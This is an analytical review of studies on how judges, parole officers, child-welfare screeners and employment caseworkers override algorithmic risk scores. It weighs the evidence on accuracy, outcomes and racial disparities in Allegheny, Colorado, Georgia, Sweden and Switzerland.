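Some of the overrides followed a recommendation from the pretrial officer who prepared the report. With a supervisor's approval, the officer could recommend departing from the model, and did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. When a judge followed such a recommendation, the study counted the decision as her override.

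The checks described earlier make it unlikely that judges' other goals explain the main result. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with looser assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk.

Rambachan's figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the finding that 90% of judges in another city did worse than a model. He also found that letting a model decide only the cases where judges made systematic mistakes would clearly produce better results than judges alone. The benefit of letting it decide every case depended on how one weighs the harm of jail against the harm of crime.

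### The randomised trial in Dane County

In the Dane County trial, the judge alone made fewer mistakes than the model did at its own, harsher cutoff. Angelova and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps partly because of the cutoff and partly because the models differed. The city they studied had built its model from data on its own defendants and updated it several times, whereas Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment, a ready-made tool.

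The number of mistakes did not change significantly when the judge was shown the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the rates of needless harshness and mistaken leniency were about the same with the recommendation as without it, for men and women and across racial groups.

One possible reason is that the recommendation changed few decisions. The judge's decision matched it about 70% of the time when the judge could see it, and also 70% of the time (659 of 943 cases) when it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation could have moved some decisions toward it and others away from it, but it clearly didn't bring the judge much closer to the model overall.

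The trial could also have missed a modest effect. It covered 1,891 cases, about 30% of which involved the main outcomes. With half of the cases in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about four percentage points in such an outcome. In Angelova and colleagues' study, overrides made outcomes worse by an average of 2.4 points. The two studies measure different things, but a trial of this size would probably not detect an effect that small.

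Other research on what happens after courts adopt these tools is less rigorous. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37%, which would lower a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

According to the American Constitution Society's brief, Kentucky's reforms barely changed incarceration, and frequent overrides may help explain why. Angelova and colleagues cite Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) as evidence that judges often reject recommendations based on risk assessments.

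### Sentencing has several lawful goals

In sentencing, it is much harder to call an override a mistake, because the law lets judges consider more than risk. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines how judges used it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often overrode the tool, and its influence weakened over time. One would expect the opposite if judges were gradually becoming too dependent on it.

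In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, always following the tool would have led to shorter sentences, less incarceration and slightly more reoffending. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had correctly imprisoned the riskier people among those with the same score, the simulation understates the rise in reoffending.

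A judge may accept a burglar's low risk score and still imprison him as punishment or to deter others, so even a perfect simulation couldn't show whether the judges were right. Virginia's legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, so it has reason to object if she does this often. But it would be objecting to how she weighs punishment against the cost of imprisonment, and a better forecast wouldn't change her decision.

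The same fact can also count both for and against an offender. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a risk model will usually give a 19-year-old a higher score than a 40-year-old. But a judge may think the 19-year-old is less to blame, or would be harmed more by prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that age, employment and marital status were among the characteristics that predicted departures from the tool's advice, and that these departures tended to be lenient.

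Race also predicted departures from the advice, and Black offenders received longer sentences. Punishment and deterrence don't justify this difference. Some of it could reflect facts about the cases that the data didn't include, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias may be responsible.

### Parole supervision in Georgia

An override in a parole case can change how closely an officer supervises someone after prison. Georgia's model gives each person a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision up to 5, high supervision from 6 to 8, and specialised supervision at 9 or 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 people released on parole between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to one of the cutoffs. Officers overrode the recommendation for 26% of them. The paper's tables give different counts of harsh overrides, but its reported averages are consistent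 only with 941 harsh and 1,254 lenient ones.

About 61% of the whole group were arrested again within three years. Harsh overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Lenient overrides made no significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers identify people who benefit from closer supervision and can safely relax it for others.

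This finding can be consistent with the bail research. Bail studies measure whether judges choose the right people, while the Georgia result combines the officers' choice of people with the effect of supervision. Suppose that closer supervision reduces the arrest rate by six percentage points for anyone who gets it. Officers who chose people at random would then also see a six-point drop after their harsh overrides. The result would show that supervision works, but it couldn't be used to assess the officers' judgement.

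The lower arrest rate may not even be an effect of supervision. Assamidanov and Powell say that the state assigned officers to parolees at random, so they could have tested this well by comparing everyone assigned to officers who override often with everyone assigned to officers who rarely do. Instead, they compared people who received an override with people who didn't. Random assignment can't make those groups alike, because the officers still chose who received one.

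The researchers argue that officers choose riskier people for closer supervision, so the true benefit is probably larger than it looks. Their data give reason to doubt this. People who received harsh overrides were about a year older than people whose officers followed the model. They had more arrests for violence, but fewer for drugs and property crime, and fewer felony arrests in total. Officers may have been considering how serious a new crime would be, while the researchers counted all new arrests equally.

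When the researchers adjusted for criminal history, the apparent benefit of harsh overrides shrank from 8.0 to 6.0 points. This drop is consistent with officers having chosen people who were already less likely to be arrested. Closer supervision may also send more people back to prison for breaking parole rules, which would reduce new arrests without improving anyone's behavior.

The finding on lenient overrides is more useful to an agency with too few officers. People whose officers chose lighter supervision than the model recommended had slightly more felony arrests on their records than people whose officers followed the model, but their later arrest rate was about the same. The margin of error allows for an increase of three or four percentage points. If there was in fact no increase, the officers may have recognised people who needed less supervision, or close supervision may do little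 for anyone near the cutoff. An agency could test these explanations by randomly assigning some people near the cutoff to lighter supervision and comparing their arrest rate with that of people whom officers choose for it.

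## Overrides in child protection screening

American child maltreatment hotlines receive more than four million calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Agencies can't visit every family, so hotline workers called screeners decide which reports an investigator should follow up. Closing a report can leave a child in serious danger. Investigating a family without problems frightens them and uses up a visit that another child may have needed.

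GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one such decision. A relative said that the parents of a one-year-old were taking cocaine and had left him alone in a filthy house, and the records showed past drug problems. But a worker who visited had found that the house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year and the father had a job, although he said he was using drugs again. A model can use the parents' records, but it would probably miss much of what the worker saw and the relative said.

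### The Allegheny tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law already required the county to investigate every report that met the statutory definition of abuse. The tool therefore affects only the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. These made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Before 2016, screeners could look up a family in the county's records, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found. Nobody told them how their cases turned out, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

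The model estimates the probability that a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates. Removal is only a proxy for harm, because it is a decision officials make. The tool converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score in the household. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The model does not use race as an input, and investigators never see the score.

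If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the tool recommends an investigation and displays a high-risk notice instead of the score. The screener then needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the tool recommends closing the report, but the screener can investigate without special permission. In all other cases, the screener sees the score and no recommendation. The cutoffs have changed over time, but the basic design makes it harder to override the tool to close a report than to investigate one.

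Supervisors still approved many lenient overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that in the tool's first 17 months, the county investigated only 66% of the reports that the tool labelled "mandatory".

### When the tool displayed wrong scores

During those months a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often a zero where the true number was higher. The model might have scored a family with four earlier reports as if it had none. The wrong scores tended to be too low, but most were close to the correct ones. Screeners didn't know about the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with those the model would have given with the right inputs.

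Screeners did respond to the tool. After adopting it, the county still investigated about 45% of reports but chose different ones. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the high-risk default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But screeners' decisions depended on more than the displayed score. When that score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Families who should have triggered the default were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct.

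Screeners and supervisors were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The county still investigated 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label, so staff overrode the mistaken labels more often. At lower scores, they treated families whose score was too high much like families whose score was correct.

The investigators' decisions suggest that screeners had good reason to distrust the low scores. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the rest.

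This is good evidence that people can protect families from a faulty computer system, but much weaker evidence that ordinary overrides help. Screeners could open the county's database and see the four earlier reports that the model had missed. In an ordinary case the model has the right inputs, so an override helps only if the screener knows something extra or weighs the facts better. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged the screeners mainly by the model's corrected score. By that standard, screeners could do no better than the repaired model.

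The screeners may not have noticed any errors. A screener who decides from the file alone will also disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. The rise from 58% to 71% shows the tool made some difference, but part of it may have come from the trouble of getting a supervisor's approval.

The comparison may also be skewed because the researchers recalculated scores after the cases had developed, when the records sometimes named a different suspected abuser. If an investigation led to that change, it could have raised the family's recalculated score, making the screener look more perceptive than she was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the false zeros.

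### Experienced and newer screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that screeners coped with the fault partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, the county might lose this protection as these screeners retired. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked with and without the tool, with 16 junior screeners, who had only worked with it, and 49 temporary screeners.

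Researchers found no evidence that senior screeners compensated better for wrong scores than newer staff did. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that newer staff were also reading the files.

However, junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely, and senior screeners investigated more families at almost every score. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the recorded facts of each case, including the alleged harm and the children's ages. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which might explain some of the difference. If it doesn't explain all of it, a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on which screener took the call.

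The higher rate could mean that senior screeners recognised danger that their colleagues missed, or that they were needlessly cautious. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of harm to the children, so they don't claim that either group made better decisions.

### How teams explain disagreement

Records show what a screener decided but not why. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning more directly in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, using transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a similar tool and randomly chose which teams could see its scores. Each team reviewed and discussed the family's history and the new report, and teams with access to the score looked at it only at the end.

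The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, but the teams discussed only the scores.

The scale is easy to misread without those percentages. In another Colorado county with a similar tool, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%. The risk rises much more over the last five points than over the first 15, and a score in the middle doesn't mean about a 50% chance of removal.

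Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view, but when a score didn't match, caseworkers usually explained why the tool was wrong. They said it relied too much on old events, gave too much weight to particular problems such as drinking, or lacked context. For instance, one team closed a report of neglect despite a score of 19, noting that the boy didn't seem malnourished and had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces".

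Many of these objections were reasonable. The model didn't use the current report, so its scores couldn't reflect a recent injury or a parent who had started drinking because of a divorce. Some families with high scores already had a social worker, and another investigation might have added little. But caseworkers didn't understand the model well. Some wrongly assumed that it counted parents' criminal records, so they could have discounted a score to correct for an old conviction that the model hadn't used.

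The bigger problem is that teams looked for faults in the score only when they disagreed with it. Neither a score of 3 nor a score of 19 accounts for a new injury, but a team that has already decided to close a report scored 3 has no reason to mention this. Criticizing scores selectively can make almost any initial decision look justified.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team reconsidered a child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, because of a score of 16. In the other, caseworkers told colleagues already investigating the family about a new allegation of sexual abuse because of a score of 20. Across all the reports, the score was not significantly associated with the decision.

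The recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, when caseworkers had received only three hours of training, and the county has since changed both the tool and its procedures. The order of the meetings may also have mattered, because a team that has already reached a provisional decision on a case may find it easier to explain away a score than to start again.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

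The other Colorado county showed its teams the score earlier, after someone had read out the report but before the team decided. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether this helped children. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. They randomly assigned households, and each household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. Teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in half of the households, and no score for children in the rest.

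The model used several hundred facts, mainly about the family's past contact with child protection services. It used no information about the current allegation and made no recommendation. Teams of about five people were free to decide whom to investigate, except for allegations where the law required or ruled out an investigation. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

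Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from the whole state, so their results didn't depend on the agency's decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit into one index, including visits for injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that good care might have prevented. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score. For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher among children whom courts removed from home than among other children. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

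These results are encouraging but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The index only just passed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them into an index. A simple count of these hospital visits fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.10.

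Access to the tool also affected how many children had index scores in the worst 1%, reducing their share from about 1.5% to 0.6%. The evidence for this result is statistically stronger, but the researchers hadn't planned the test in advance, and the difference is only about 20 children.

### Why the score may have helped

Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and they were no more likely than before to investigate families with high scores. Investigating more of these families therefore doesn't explain why teams did better.

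The teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores when they had the tool. Children whose reports they closed with the tool later had less harm on the hospital index than children whose reports they closed without it. No investigator visited either group, so the difference probably came from which reports the teams chose to close. Investigators also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't.

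Grimon and Mills think that the score changed what teams paid attention to. Normally somebody has to search through the family's history and interpret it. A score summarises that history, which could free the team to ask what has changed and whether the new allegation is serious. The teams' notes give this some support. When the score was available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and they more often used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

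The notes aren't proof that the tool worked this way, because a change in a few common words is only an indirect sign of better reasoning. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any number might have reminded teams to consider the family's past. But any such reminder must have come from the number itself, since teams without access also checked the tool and wrote down that there was no score.

Teams may have considered both how much danger the child was in and whether an investigation would help. Thirty percent of the children with a score of 20 had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have achieved little.

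The trial also offers evidence on whether the county should require an investigation at the highest scores, as Allegheny does by default. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed without investigating, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Teams that could see the score apparently left fewer endangered children at home without a visit, so requiring an investigation would have added less protection.

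Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the model alone had chosen the same number of families to investigate. They made assumptions that favoured the model. One was that a child whom only the humans would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. The teams with the tool still did slightly better than the model alone, although the difference was well within the margin of error. The Colorado teams had the allegation itself, which the model lacked. This gave them a much better chance of adding something useful than the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues, who had little information beyond the report that contained the score.

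### Race and the decision to investigate

About half of Allegheny's neglect reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's population is Black. Before the county adopted the tool, it was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap was 6 points.

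After the tool was introduced, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points, mostly because of changes in high-scoring reports, where screeners needed approval to close the case. The gap in removals from home also fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. These estimates assume that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, and it had been fairly stable before 2016. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), an independent evaluation found no large or consistent racial differences in outcomes, and found that part of the tool's initial gain in accuracy faded.

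Other research suggests that screeners reduced a racial gap that the tool would have created. A Pulitzer Center article reports that if the tool had selected a similar share of calls by itself, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children. The study that GroupLens describes also concluded that screeners' decisions were less unequal than the tool's would have been alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people.

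The two findings are compatible because the tool and the screeners can each reduce a gap the other would cause. Suppose a county receives reports about 100 Black and 100 white families, and 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white families have high scores. Without a tool, screeners investigate 75% of the high-scoring Black families, 50% of the high-scoring white families and 35% of everyone else. In total, they investigate 51 Black families and 38 white families, a gap of 13. A tool that selected the 89 families with the highest scores would include all 60 high-scoring families, Black and white alike, and 29 others. If 16 of those 29 were Black, the overall gap would be 23.

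Now suppose that screeners keep the final say, but a default leads them to investigate 75% of high-scoring families of either race. To keep the total at 89 investigations, they reduce the share of other families they investigate to about 31%. They then investigate 49 Black families and 40 white ones, and the gap falls to 9. Half of the improvement comes from investigating more white families, which doesn't reduce the number of Black families investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a similar pattern in Allegheny. After the county introduced the tool, it investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children. Logan Stapleton, a researcher quoted by the Pulitzer Center, complained that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families".

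The Colorado trial also found a smaller racial gap when teams had the tool, especially among families with low scores. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some comparisons rest on as few as 23 children. The tool also seemed to reduce differences in harm by ethnicity, sex and income, though these reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for these differences, which the researchers later traced to a software problem.

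A smaller gap in investigation rates between groups doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. A county could eliminate the gap by choosing which families to investigate by lottery, but it would miss many children in danger. If children in one group face more harm, perhaps because their families are poorer, equal rates of investigation could leave more of them unprotected.

In reply, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a method from Baron, Doyle and colleagues to compare Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Before the county used the tool, it was still 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children, and this gap also narrowed afterwards. They also counted needless investigations and wrongly closed reports, judging both by whether a court later removed the child. Both kinds of mistake became less common for Black and white children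 alike, so narrowing the gap doesn't seem to have made screening less accurate.

This is a good answer to the worry about a lottery, because a lottery would have increased the number of mistakes. But it depends heavily on removals, and an investigation makes a removal more likely, so a needless investigation can count as correct. Investigators didn't see the score, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. According to Child Welfare Monitor, researchers have compared Allegheny's scores with hospital records of children's injuries. The same records could show whether children were safe after screeners closed their reports against the tool's advice.

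## Assigning job programmes and housing by need or by benefit

A forecast of risk gives a bail judge much of the information needed to decide whom to detain, because detaining the defendants most likely to miss their hearings prevents the most missed hearings. An employment service with 100 places on a training course has a harder problem. A forecast can show who is likely to stay unemployed, but not whose chances the course would improve. A 61-year-old welder whose shipyard has closed may have poor prospects with or without the course, and a nurse will probably find work either way, so the person who gains most may be somebody in between.

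Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, turns this choice into a formula. Let $y_0$ be a person's chance of finding a job without help, and $g$ the treatment effect, meaning how much the programme would raise that chance. Let $a$, between 0 and 1, be the weight the agency puts on need. A person gets a place if

$$a(1-y_0) + (1-a)g > s$$

where the cutoff $s$ depends on how many places the agency can afford.

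Suppose a course would raise A's chance of a job from 20% to 25%, and B's from 50% to 65%. A's need is greater by 0.3 and B's benefit is greater by 0.1. If need has weight $a$ and benefit has weight $1-a$, A comes first only when $0.3a > 0.1(1-a)$, or $a > 0.25$. An agency that cared only about getting people into work would choose B, because 100 places would lead to 15 extra jobs if they went to people like B and 5 if they went to people like A.

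Officials still have reasons to give need some weight. Rambjer suggests that a programme can have benefits other than a quick job, such as new skills, and assumes that these matter most to people with the worst prospects. A government may also think that it should help the worst-off first. Sweden's government asks its employment service both to prioritise people at risk of long-term unemployment and to improve matching between jobseekers and jobs.

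A model that predicts only $y_0$ ranks A first whatever the agency's weights are, so a caseworker who gives the place to B may be right even if the model's forecasts are perfect. Rambjer argues that ranking by risk alone is best only if the treatment effect falls steadily as people's prospects improve, but this condition is slightly too strict. With $a=0.5$, ranking by risk correctly puts A first although B gains more, because A's greater need outweighs the difference in gains. Her condition is required for the ranking to be right at every weight.

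The people most in need may often also be those who benefit most. According to Rambjer, existing studies generally find that programmes do more for people at higher risk of unemployment. Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2025) found in *What Works for the Unemployed?* that jobseekers exposed to offshoring, who tend to suffer larger and longer job losses, also gained more from classroom training. But many of these comparisons use very broad groups, such as people above and below the median risk, and a pattern that holds on average can easily fail to hold between two people competing for the last place on a programme.

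An agency could build a model of $g$ instead, but this is much harder. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a course, so the agency needs either an experiment or unusually detailed records of why some people got a place and others didn't.

### Caseworkers and a mediocre model

Rambjer studied how Swedish caseworkers use a model that predicts need. A newly unemployed person registers online and books a remote meeting with a caseworker, who decides whether the person should search for work alone or join a programme. The programme could be coaching from a private firm or something more intensive, such as vocational training or a language course. Because the booking system assigns caseworkers more or less at random, different caseworkers see similar jobseekers on average.

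The model uses 26 facts to predict whether someone will find work within six months. It recommends that people who score above a cutoff search for work alone and that those below it join a programme. Caseworkers see only the recommended category, not the score. They can correct the facts and run the model again, so some of their disagreements with the model may never appear as overrides.

The model wasn't very good. The agency put its accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on the average characteristics of people's postcodes. Its training data also had gaps. When staff checked case files by hand, 20 to 25% contained a note, missing from that data, that the person had found work or started studying. The agency introduced a replacement in April 2023, with a reported accuracy of 74.9%. Caseworkers in 2022, the year Rambjer studied, therefore had a model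 that was fairly easy to outperform.

Her data cover 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers. They overrode about 9% of the recommendations to search for work alone and 54% of the recommendations to join a programme. Roughly 11,000 overrides sent people into programmes and 6,500 kept people out, which raised the share of people sent to programmes from about 9% to nearly 13%. It's hard to call either kind of override harsh or lenient, because a programme offers help but someone who refuses a place can face a cut in benefits.

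The overrides made the agency worse at identifying people who could manage alone. Among those whom caseworkers left to search alone, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the model had selected the same proportion of people. Without that adjustment, the results were almost equal. 56.5% of the caseworkers' group found work, and Rambjer estimates that the figure would have been 56.6% if caseworkers had always followed the model. But caseworkers left fewer people to search alone, so their group should have had better prospects. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the model.

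These figures depend on the extrapolation method that Angelova and colleagues developed for bail. Bounds calculated without extrapolation are too wide to be very useful here.

Caseworkers probably did slightly better than random assignment. Rambjer writes that their job rate was 0.5 percentage points lower than under random assignment, but her table shows it 0.5 points higher. Only the table fits her other estimates, which put the model's job rate 1.8 points above random assignment and 1.3 points above the caseworkers'. About 71% of caseworkers did better than random assignment.

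The agency had also weakened the model before caseworkers saw its recommendations. From September 2022, it raised the cutoff for people who had been unemployed for more than about six months, which moved places towards them and away from newer jobseekers with worse prospects. Without this kind of adjustment, the model's scores would have beaten the lottery by 2.8 points instead of 1.8. The cutoff policy reduced accuracy by nearly as much as all the caseworkers' overrides. It may still have served a purpose, since people who have already been out of work for a long time are among those the government wants to help.

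Rambjer's paper is a draft from October 2025 that she used to apply for academic jobs, so some of its figures may change. A later version is part of her doctoral thesis. Uppsala University's summary of the thesis, in *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026), gives the same overall result, that overrides made targeting less accurate and lowered employment.

### Did caseworkers trade need for benefit?

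The 1.3-point gap doesn't prove that caseworkers made bad forecasts, because they may be aiming for the largest treatment effects rather than the greatest need. Fredriksson and Rambjer make this point in *Prediction versus discretion*, which describes their continuing project on the same service. A caseworker who knowingly gives B the place will look worse than the model at identifying need.

If caseworkers were making this trade successfully, more people should have found work overall. To test this, Rambjer compared caseworkers who override often with those who rarely do. Hoffman and colleagues made the same comparison among hiring managers, but the Swedish booking system makes Rambjer's much more convincing.

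Employment was lower when caseworkers overrode more. Rambjer's estimate implies about ten fewer people in full-time work after six months for every 100 overrides, with a plausible range of about three to 18. At the average override rate of 13.5%, this lowers the employment rate by 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months, the estimated loss was about half as large and could easily have been zero, but the data at 12 months cover fewer than half the cases. Earnings over the year were about 3% lower.

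Some short-term loss is normal when more people join programmes, because people on a course have less time to look for work. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation, though, because the results were only slightly weaker when Rambjer excluded people who were still on a programme. She also found that most of the loss came from which people caseworkers sent to programmes, not how many.

A year may still be too short to judge vocational training, since someone who spends nine months learning a trade has little time left to use it. The study is good evidence that overrides didn't help people find work quickly, but it doesn't rule out a later benefit.

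Rambjer thinks caseworkers were probably pursuing benefit but were bad at predicting it. She argues that poor forecasting of need can't explain the whole gap on need, because caseworkers' forecasts were better than chance in a group of cases where she could check them. This doesn't follow. Someone who forecasts need a little better than chance but worse than the model would produce the results she found without having any other aim. The employment figures show that any attempt to trade need for benefit went badly, but not whether caseworkers made one.

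The caseworkers who beat the model at judging need also had a higher share of all their people in work after six months, 42.7% compared with 37.5% for the others. They overrode the model less often and were no more experienced or better paid. But Rambjer sorted caseworkers by the job rate among people left to search alone, who make up 87% of the total, so a caseworker who happened to be assigned more employable people would rank higher on both measures.

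Among people sent to programmes, the pattern after a year was the opposite, with 32.8% of the weaker caseworkers' jobseekers having found full-time work, compared with 24.5% of the better caseworkers'. The weaker caseworkers may have been good at choosing people whom a programme would help, or they may have sent more people who, like the nurse, would have found a job anyway.

### The reasons caseworkers gave

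Caseworkers had to record a reason when they overrode a recommendation for private coaching. Rambjer read and classified these reasons. For each category, she compared the share of people who found full-time work within six months with the 55.6% she would expect if caseworkers had picked people at random. The table covers overrides that left people to search for work alone.

| Recorded reason | Overrides | Job rate compared with 55.6% |
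|---|---|---|
| Already has some work, or starts a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Gets help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

A job offer is a good example of a broken leg, because the model has no record of it.

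The agency's own guidelines generally exclude people who have a job starting within 90 days, sit on a company's board or already get help from one of these employer and union bodies. These three reasons account for nearly three-quarters of the overrides in the table. A caseworker who turns down a board member with poor job prospects is applying a rule, so the job rate doesn't show whether she could have forecast his prospects correctly.

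Caseworkers' forecasting skill should be clearest in the 502 cases where they cited good prospects. About 62% of these people found work, which suggests some skill. This figure may understate that skill, because the agency mostly recommended coaching to people who had been unemployed for at least six months, and their prospects were probably below average. The evidence is rather shaky, though, because a separate breakdown in the paper, which uses only 69 such cases, gives much lower job rates of 35% for the weaker caseworkers and 56% for the better ones.

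The people who declined a programme are the hardest to judge. Only about 24% of them found work within six months, so by need they should have been among the first to get a place. The caseworker could have insisted, and referred anyone who still refused to the unit that decides on benefit sanctions. But someone who doesn't want coaching may gain little from it, and if places are scarce, someone else could benefit more. Letting them decline could therefore be a sensible guess about their gain from the programme ($g$), even if it looks like a mistake about how they would fare without it ($y_0$).

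Caseworkers didn't have to record reasons for most overrides, including the thousands that moved people into programmes when the model had recommended that they search for work alone. The agency most needs explanations for these overrides, because they used places that the model would have left for someone else.

### Natives and immigrants

The Swedish model's inputs include a person's country of birth and the share of non-European citizens in their postcode. It recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Caseworkers closed most of this gap, mainly by adding natives. They sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives to programmes.

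Rambjer describes the model as biased against natives. She multiplies the share of each group sent to programmes by the group's average job prospects relative to everyone's, and treats any remaining difference between the groups as bias. By this measure, the model's bias was about 7 percentage points.

However, the measure can show bias even when a model is perfect. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In the first, 60 people have a 20% chance of finding work and everyone else has a 60% chance. In the second, 160 people have a 20% chance and the rest have a 60% chance. A model that sends exactly the people with a 20% chance to a programme treats everyone with the same prospects alike. But the groups' average prospects are close, at 57.6% and 53.6%, while the shares sent to programmes are 6% and 16%, so Rambjer's measure would show about 9 points of bias. Her result therefore shows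 that immigrants got many more recommendations than their average prospects would suggest, but not that the model treated a native and an immigrant with the same prospects differently.

It is also unclear which group lost out. Calling the gap a bias against natives assumes that a programme place is worth having, but the extra places that caseworkers gave natives don't seem to have helped them find work quickly. At the average override rate, overrides lowered natives' employment after six months by about 1.6 percentage points. Rambjer concludes that overrides had no effect on immigrants, but her estimate for them is a loss of about 0.9 points with a wide margin of error, so we can't tell from the data whether the effects on the two groups differed.

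The model recommended programmes for a larger share of women (9.7%) than men (8.4%), but caseworkers sent a larger share of men (14.3%) than women (12.3%).

### Swiss caseworkers and advice about benefit

Swedish caseworkers may have been bad at predicting treatment effects, as Swiss caseworkers appear to have been in 1998. Lechner and Smith's *What is the value added by caseworkers?* (2007) examines whether the Swiss caseworkers assigned each unemployed person to the programme that would most improve their chance of a job. It reports that they achieved roughly the same employment rate as a lottery would have. Statistical rules based on recorded facts would have done substantially better, even with a limited number of places on each programme.

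These caseworkers had no model to override, so the study tests their unaided judgement. It also relies on comparing people who looked alike in administrative records but went to different programmes. If caseworkers chose programmes for reasons missing from the records, such as a jobseeker's enthusiasm for a particular trade, the study could overstate or understate how well they chose. Even so, their failure to do better than chance is discouraging, because matching unemployed people to programmes is part of their job.

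*Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, by Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, evaluated a Swiss system that predicted how each jobseeker would fare on each programme and suggested the best one. Unlike the Swedish model, it predicted benefit. In several pilot offices, half of the caseworkers received its advice and the other half served as a control group. Rambjer reports that caseworkers mostly didn't follow the advice, and that employment didn't differ significantly between the groups.

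Hardly anyone acted on the predictions, so the pilot doesn't show that they were useless. It also doesn't show that caseworkers were right to ignore them. If caseworkers' private information had been valuable, they might have been expected to do better than a lottery in 1998.

A later Swiss experiment found that caseworkers can respond to a forecast of need in the opposite way to what was intended. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied the canton of Fribourg, where a model predicted how long each new jobseeker would stay unemployed. The canton wanted to identify people at risk of long unemployment and support them early. From October 2013 to February 2014, 86 caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their cases, which covered 3,183 jobseekers in all. The prediction came with no recommended action.

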